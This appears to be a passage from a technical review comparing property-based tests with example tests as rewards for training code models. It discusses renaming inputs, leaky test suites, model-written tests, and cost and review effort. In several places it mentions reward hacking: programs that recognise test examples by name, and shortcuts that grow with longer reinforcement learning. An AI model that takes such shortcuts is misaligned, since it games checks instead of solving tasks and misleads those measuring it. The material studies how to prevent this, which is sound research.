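For instance, the length of the shortest route through a network doesn't depend on what the places are called. One trusted example can therefore be turned into as many new ones as the tester wants:

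```python
def rename(edges, start, end):
    old = sorted({v for a, b, _ in edges for v in (a, b)} | {start, end})
    new = dict(zip(old, random.sample(range(10**6), len(old))))
    return [(new[a], new[b], w) for a, b, w in edges], new[start], new[end]

edges, start, end = example_input
assert shortest_length(*rename(edges, start, end)) == example_output
```

A program that looks up the example by its place names now fails. It could still recognise the example by its distances, so the tester might also multiply every distance by a random factor and expect the answer to scale by the same factor. Neither change alters the shape of the network, so if the example has no dead ends, a program that fails on dead ends will still pass.

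Renaming is also wrong for some tasks. A function that sorts words depends on their spelling, and a route finder that breaks ties alphabetically may return a different route after renaming. As with any other property, someone has to check that the specification allows the change. Helff and colleagues tested on only one logic benchmark, so it is still unknown how well renaming works as a reward for ordinary code.

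### When stricter tests made little difference

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made a similar comparison on ordinary Python problems and found almost no effect. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The reward for one copy came from the original tests, about three per task, and the reward for the other came from roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

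On held-out problems, the copy trained with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and its lead was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The held-out scores also came from generated tests, which should, if anything, have favoured that copy. For two other models of similar size, the difference stayed within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The two studies' results probably differ because listing names is one trick that works on every train task, while the gaps in the MBPP tests varied by task. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs Zhang compared were different. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved old mistakes without teaching new ones.

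Longer training may also lead to more shortcuts. Olmo-3 with 32 billion parameters used no shortcuts on the train tasks, but Olmo-3.1, which had a longer run of reinforcement learning, used 13. Zhang's runs with small models were probably too short to rule out a similar increase.

This suggests looking first for weaknesses shared across tasks when deciding whether to add properties to a reward. A property that blocks a trick that works on many tasks could be valuable. Properties that only make a decent set of example tests stricter, one task at a time, may not help a small model much in a short training run. They would still make the reward a more accurate measure of progress, since the original tests inflated Zhang's training scores.

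### Rewards from model-written example tests

There is more evidence on example tests written by models, and it is fairly encouraging. Of the methods for producing such tests, HARDTESTGEN is the closest to property-based testing. According to *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a model writes programs that generate inputs and programs that validate them, and trusted solutions are then run to get the expected outputs. This gave much better coverage and accuracy than asking a model for the inputs directly. The method is essentially property-based testing with agreement with a reference solution as the only property, so it avoids false properties but needs a correct program for every task.

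In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write both the input and the expected output of a test. The model sees a problem and a faulty program, and earns a reward if its expected output is correct and the program fails the test. Once the model can expose the fault, another model supplies a wrong program that passes its current test. The trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a correct test that exposed the fault 36.99% of the time, compared with 16.24% for an earlier model of the same size. The researchers report that these tests also worked better as a reward for training code models. However, they used a reference solution to check every expected output while training the test writer.

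*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (CURE, 2025) used tests written by a trained 4-billion-parameter model as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B. The gains were comparable to those from trusted tests, which shows that a small model can write tests good enough to train a larger one. This is the closest published parallel to training on model-written properties.

However, the test writer had learned from trusted tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that CURE's main training method needs no reference solutions but uses trusted unit tests for its tasks to help label the generated programs. A team with no trusted answers couldn't repeat the whole procedure.

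*Code-A1* (2026) trains a coder and a test writer against each other, and reports that the coder does as well as or better than one trained on a fixed set of trusted tests. The test writer could win by writing tests with wrong expected outputs, which correct programs fail, so its reward also depends on whether its tests are valid. A model that writes properties would need the same safeguard, because false properties also make correct programs fail.

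Tao and colleagues' reward for their tester could serve as a model for this. It gives a test nothing unless the test fails on the unrepaired code and passes on the accepted fix. It then runs the test on up to eight other fixes, which the official tests have already labelled right or wrong, and computes the balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) + \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{wrong})}{2} = \frac{1 + J}{2}$$

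In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, $J$ determines whether training with random reward errors makes correct programs more common. A test earns a reward of 0.2 if its balanced accuracy is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8, and 1.0 only if it classifies every fix correctly. Tests therefore lose reward for being too strict or too weak. The same scoring would work for a model that writes properties, as long as each training task includes both correct and wrong programs.

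## Whether properties take less work than example tests

Property-based tests and example tests both involve five jobs: stating what the program must do, choosing inputs, making sure the test itself is right, running it, and investigating any failures. A language model can do most of the writing, but somebody still has to check what it wrote.

| Job | Example test | Property-based test | What a model leaves for review |
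|---|---|---|---|
| state the requirement | work out the output for one input | find a rule that covers every valid input | whether the specification implies it |
| choose inputs | pick a few | write a generator | whether the inputs are valid and rare cases appear |
| check the test | recompute each expected output | look for exceptions to the rule | the same work, unless a trusted program can do it |
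| run the test | one run per example | 100 or more runs per property | nothing |
| sort out failures | compare two outputs | decide whether the input was valid and the rule true | the doubtful cases |

When a language model writes the tests, people don't have to type them or know Hypothesis, but a reviewer still has to judge whether they match the specification. The reviewer can confirm an example test such as `my_sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]` at a glance, but there may be dozens of them. A task may need only three or four properties, but each takes more thought because a false one can look right at first, as GPT-4's rule about the ISO year does.

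### When checking is easier than solving

Graph colouring is the standard case for properties. The task is to give each node of a network one of `k` colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network, but a complete check is short:

```python
def good_colouring(nodes, edges, colour, k):
    return (all(colour.get(v) in range(k) for v in nodes)
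            and all(colour[a] != colour[b] for a, b in edges))
```

An example test with one expected output works badly for graph colouring, because a triangle has six correct colourings with three colours and the test would reject five of them. Properties suit factorising a large number, because multiplying the factors and testing whether they are prime takes far less computation than finding them.

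In *PGS*, a revised paper on Property-Generated Solver, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can often write a reliable check for a problem it can't solve, because the check needs simpler logic. They call this the asymmetry of verification. Their argument is plausible for graph colouring, but a check that runs faster isn't always easier to write. In Python, sorting a list takes one call to `sorted`, while checking the result takes two assertions.

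Properties also save work because one rule covers any number of inputs. A tester who wants a 99% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of inputs needs about 459 random draws. Running that many against a property means changing one setting, while example tests would require someone to supply 459 expected outputs. A person who picks inputs well needs far fewer examples, though, because many faults occur at boundaries that are easy to guess.

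### When a complete property is a second program

Properties save much less when many particular rules fix the output. Suppose a parcel of up to 2 kg costs €4, each further kilogram or part of one adds €1.50, express delivery doubles the price, and delivery to an island adds €6. The only complete property is that the price is correct, and checking it means calculating the price:

```python
def expected_postage(kg, express, island):
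    price = 4 + 1.5 * max(0, ceil(kg - 2))
    if express:
        price *= 2
    return price + (6 if island else 0)
```

This check is as long as the program it tests, and it can contain the same mistake. The description doesn't make clear whether express delivery also doubles the island charge, so the models that write the program and the check could both guess wrong. One line from the company's price list would settle this, because a 3 kg parcel sent by express to an island costs €17 if the island charge isn't doubled and €23 if it is.

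Some properties take less work to write, such as the rule that a heavier parcel never costs less to ship than a lighter one. But a program that charges twice the right price for every parcel satisfies that rule.

A second program can still be worth writing. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, an agent wrote a 92-line model of cronie's scheduling rules that exposed a real fault. Given a job that should run every second day of the week starting on Sunday, cronie also listed a run at midnight on Monday. That much work makes sense for a widely used program but is harder to justify for one training problem among thousands, especially since someone also has to check the 92 lines.

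Tasks that ask for the best answer fall between these extremes. *PGS* includes one about a string of 0s and 1s. A move flips every character up to a chosen position, or every character from a chosen position onwards. The program has to return the smallest total number of character flips, counting repeats, that makes all the characters equal. Checking that a sequence of moves works is easy, but checking that no other sequence has a smaller total is much harder, and the program returns only the total, not the moves.

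A slow program that handles only small inputs often avoids this problem. Repeating a move undoes it and the order doesn't matter, so an eight-character string has only 65,536 combinations of moves. A tester can try them all and compare the lowest cost with the candidate's answer. The slow program is a second implementation, but it is easier to get right than a fast one.

He and colleagues show a check of this kind for a game in which players pass a ball a given number of times. The candidate program used shortcuts to add up the players' numbers and was more than 50 lines long. For games of up to 100 passes, the check used a short loop to follow the ball one pass at a time. It got a total of 4 where the candidate got 5.

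### What counted as an accurate check

The most striking evidence for properties comes from the 2025 version of the same work. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 1.1% of hard contest problems directly, while 48.9% of the checks it generated for them were accurate. The 2026 version repeats the comparison with a stronger model on 100 problems, and also reports how accurate the checks are after screening them against the public examples.

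| Model | Difficulty | Correct programs | Accurate checks | Accurate after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | easy | 62.4% | 82.4% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | medium | 17.5% | 62.8% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | hard | 1.1% | 48.9% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | easy | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | medium | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
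| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | hard | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |

It is unclear what "accurate" means in the 2025 paper, which describes it only as accuracy in formulating checks that are meant to test correctness. The paper also notes that it is often hard to tell whether a property covers the whole requirement or just part of it. A correct program has to meet every requirement, but a check could count as accurate while testing very little. By that standard, a model could score close to 100% by asserting that each output has the right type.

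The string-flipping task shows how large the difference can be. The printed checks on the output require the cost to be zero when all the characters already match, positive otherwise, and never negative. All three properties are true, but a program that returns 0 for uniform strings and 1 for all others would pass, even though the right answer for "0011" is 2. A further check exposed the faulty program by testing whether one of its internal variables was finite. A reward can't rely on such a check, because another candidate program may not have that variable.

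When Zhang and Zhai required checks to be complete as well as correct, even the best model wrote such checks for only about a quarter of methods. Those methods came from real projects, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that writing a complete check is often hard too.

The gap between correct programs and accurate checks also depends on how hard the task is for the model. For the stronger model, the gap is one problem out of 32 on easy problems. On 34 hard problems, it wrote 11 correct programs and 26 accurate sets of checks, which rose to 30 after screening. Those four extra sets needed trusted examples, so the properties didn't remove the need for them. In a step-by-step test of the whole repair system, generating the properties raised the share of problems solved by 1.3 points, and screening them raised it by 3.1.

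### Properties and examples on the same faults

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, compared property-based tests with example tests. Of the 164 standard solutions in HumanEval, 21 failed the more thorough tests in HumanEval+. They dropped five with ambiguous specifications, which left 16 programs with faults in edge cases or performance. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for each program, and a failed assertion or a run of more than 15 seconds counted as catching the fault.

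| Tests that caught the fault | Programs |
|---|---|
| both kinds | 9 |
| properties only | 2 |
| examples only | 2 |
| neither | 3 |

Property-based tests and example tests each caught 11 of the 16 faults (68.75%), and together they caught 13 (81.25%). A significance test on the difference between the two kinds gave p = 1.00, but the study had little chance of finding one because their results differed on only four programs. Even if one kind had caught all four of those faults and the other none, p would have been 0.125. The benefit of combining them is also uncertain, because the combined set contains more tests, and a second batch of the same kind might also have caught a few more faults.

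In three individual cases, the choice of inputs decided the result, so property-based tests still require the work of writing a good generator. For a slow Fibonacci function, the property required only that the result not be negative, which checks almost nothing. It caught the fault because the generator went up to 100 and the program ran out of time, while the examples stopped at 35. For a function that should behave differently for prime numbers, the examples included 0, -1 and -7, where the program was wrong, but every property-based test started at 1. In the third case, an example tested two trailing spaces, which the generator never produced.

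The number of faulty tests supports properties more strongly. Before scoring, Tanaka and colleagues removed 7 of 146 property-based tests (4.8%) and 48 of 468 example tests (10.3%) because they crashed, stated false properties or had wrong expected outputs. At least one property-based test was faulty for 5 of the 16 programs, and at least one example test was faulty for 12 of the 16. Without this screening, an all-or-nothing reward could have given correct programs a score of 0 on nearly a third of the tasks with properties and three quarters with examples. This difference is consistent with results from PBT-Bench, where wrong expected values caused most failures under the open-ended prompt.

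Some of that gap exists because the model wrote more examples than properties, about 29 compared with 9 per program. A false property can also be harder to spot than a wrong expected output. The study doesn't report how long the removal took, though it is part of the work people still have to do when a model writes the tests.

### What takes people's time

*Property-based testing in practice* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) studied experienced users of the method. According to Shukla and colleagues, those users said finding good properties was the hardest part, but they also valued properties as short, readable statements of what code should do. When a model writes the properties, it takes over the hardest part, and the reviewer has something shorter than the program to read.

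Shukla and colleagues also cite a result from Ravi and Coblenz in favour of properties. Across 40 Python projects, each property-based test killed about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, after allowing for coverage. However, this ratio doesn't measure the effort each test takes. Developers also choose where to write properties, probably in code that suits property-based testing. The ratio could be much smaller for a model told to write properties for every task in a training set.

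A literature search found no study that timed people writing or reviewing both property-based tests and example tests. In the closest experiment, *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps*, Xiong, Su and colleagues (2026) asked ten graduate students to write some properties in plain English and others as code. A tool built on a language model then turned the English descriptions into code.

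| | Plain English, then the tool | Code by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average writing time | 273 seconds | 626 seconds |
| Correct properties | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Students took 56% less time to write the descriptions than to write the code by hand, and most of the errors in the hand-written code came from unfamiliarity with the testing framework. The students worked without code completion, which probably widened the gap. More importantly, each student first watched a video that demonstrated the expected behaviour, so the experiment left out the work of thinking of a property. The time for the descriptions also didn't include reviewing the generated code.

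That review would have been necessary. Xiong and colleagues took 118 descriptions that the tool had translated correctly and reworded each one ten times. The tool mistranslated about one in eight of the new versions. It ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and newer models would probably do better.

Asking for fewer properties also reduces the work. Shukla and colleagues told their requirements-first agent to concentrate on a few promising properties. It wrote about 23 tests per application, compared with 55 for the agent that saw only the code, and found slightly more bugs. It also kept its properties in a separate plain-English file, so a reviewer could compare them with the requirements without reading any test code.

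### Costs in money and machine time

Maaz and colleagues spent $5,474 on model calls to produce 984 bug reports with Agentic-PBT, or $5.56 per report. Since 56% of the reports they sampled were valid, they estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. They call this an upper bound because developers who know the code could direct the agent better. But if none of the low-scoring reports left out of the sample were valid, the cost rises to about $12.40 per valid bug.

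Neither figure includes people's time. If a reviewer spent an hour on each report at $50 an hour, each valid bug would cost another $89. The newer tests from Naziri and colleagues also need human review. Their agent with Claude Opus 5 cost $671 for 300 features, and an estimated 190 of its 627 distinct failures were real faults. That is about $3.50 per real fault, but someone has to sort through more than two false failures for each one.

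When tests are used as a reward, the cost per task is more useful than the cost per bug. At the agent's rate of about $2.24 per feature with Opus 5, tests for the 3,521 problems in the training set of one study of pass-rate rewards would cost about $7,900. With GLM-5.3-Flash they would cost about $150. Small programming problems should be cheaper to test than features of large programs. But reviewing five properties per problem, at one minute per property, would take 293 hours. None of these studies priced example tests from the same agent, so it isn't clear which kind is cheaper to generate.

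The three harnesses that Naziri and colleagues wrote for whole programs added little work. Each took half an hour to write and served two programs, and the three totaled 511 lines, equal to 1.8% of the test code the agent wrote for those programs. A candidate that is a single Python function needs no such harness.

Running the tests is the only job that clearly takes longer with properties. In the comparison by Tanaka and colleagues, property-based tests took 2.5 seconds on average and example tests took 1.0. Over a million candidate programs, the difference comes to about 415 hours of processor time, which is easy to spread over many machines, unlike 293 hours of careful reading.

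### Choosing by type of task

A practical way to choose between properties and example tests is to write the complete requirement for the output in plain English before asking for any tests. If the requirement is much simpler than a method for producing the output, properties should save work. If it needs as many special cases as the program, trusted examples are usually the better choice.

| Type of task | What to use |
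|---|---|
| many correct answers that are easy to check, such as colouring a network | properties, with a few examples to screen them |
| a known inverse or relation, such as encoding and decoding | properties, plus examples to catch programs that satisfy the relation trivially |
| one correct answer set by many particular rules, such as postage | trusted examples for each rule and for rules that interact, with simple properties as a gate |
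| the shortest, cheapest or largest answer | properties for validity, plus a slow exact program on small inputs |
| a trusted solution already exists | a comparison with its output on generated inputs, allowing for ties |
| the specification leaves important cases open | neither, until someone settles those cases |

Most tasks call for both properties and example tests. Tanaka and colleagues recommend checking the properties on at least 100 generated inputs, followed by five to ten examples, though they didn't test that mix. The examples should come from the task's author, a published table or another trusted source.
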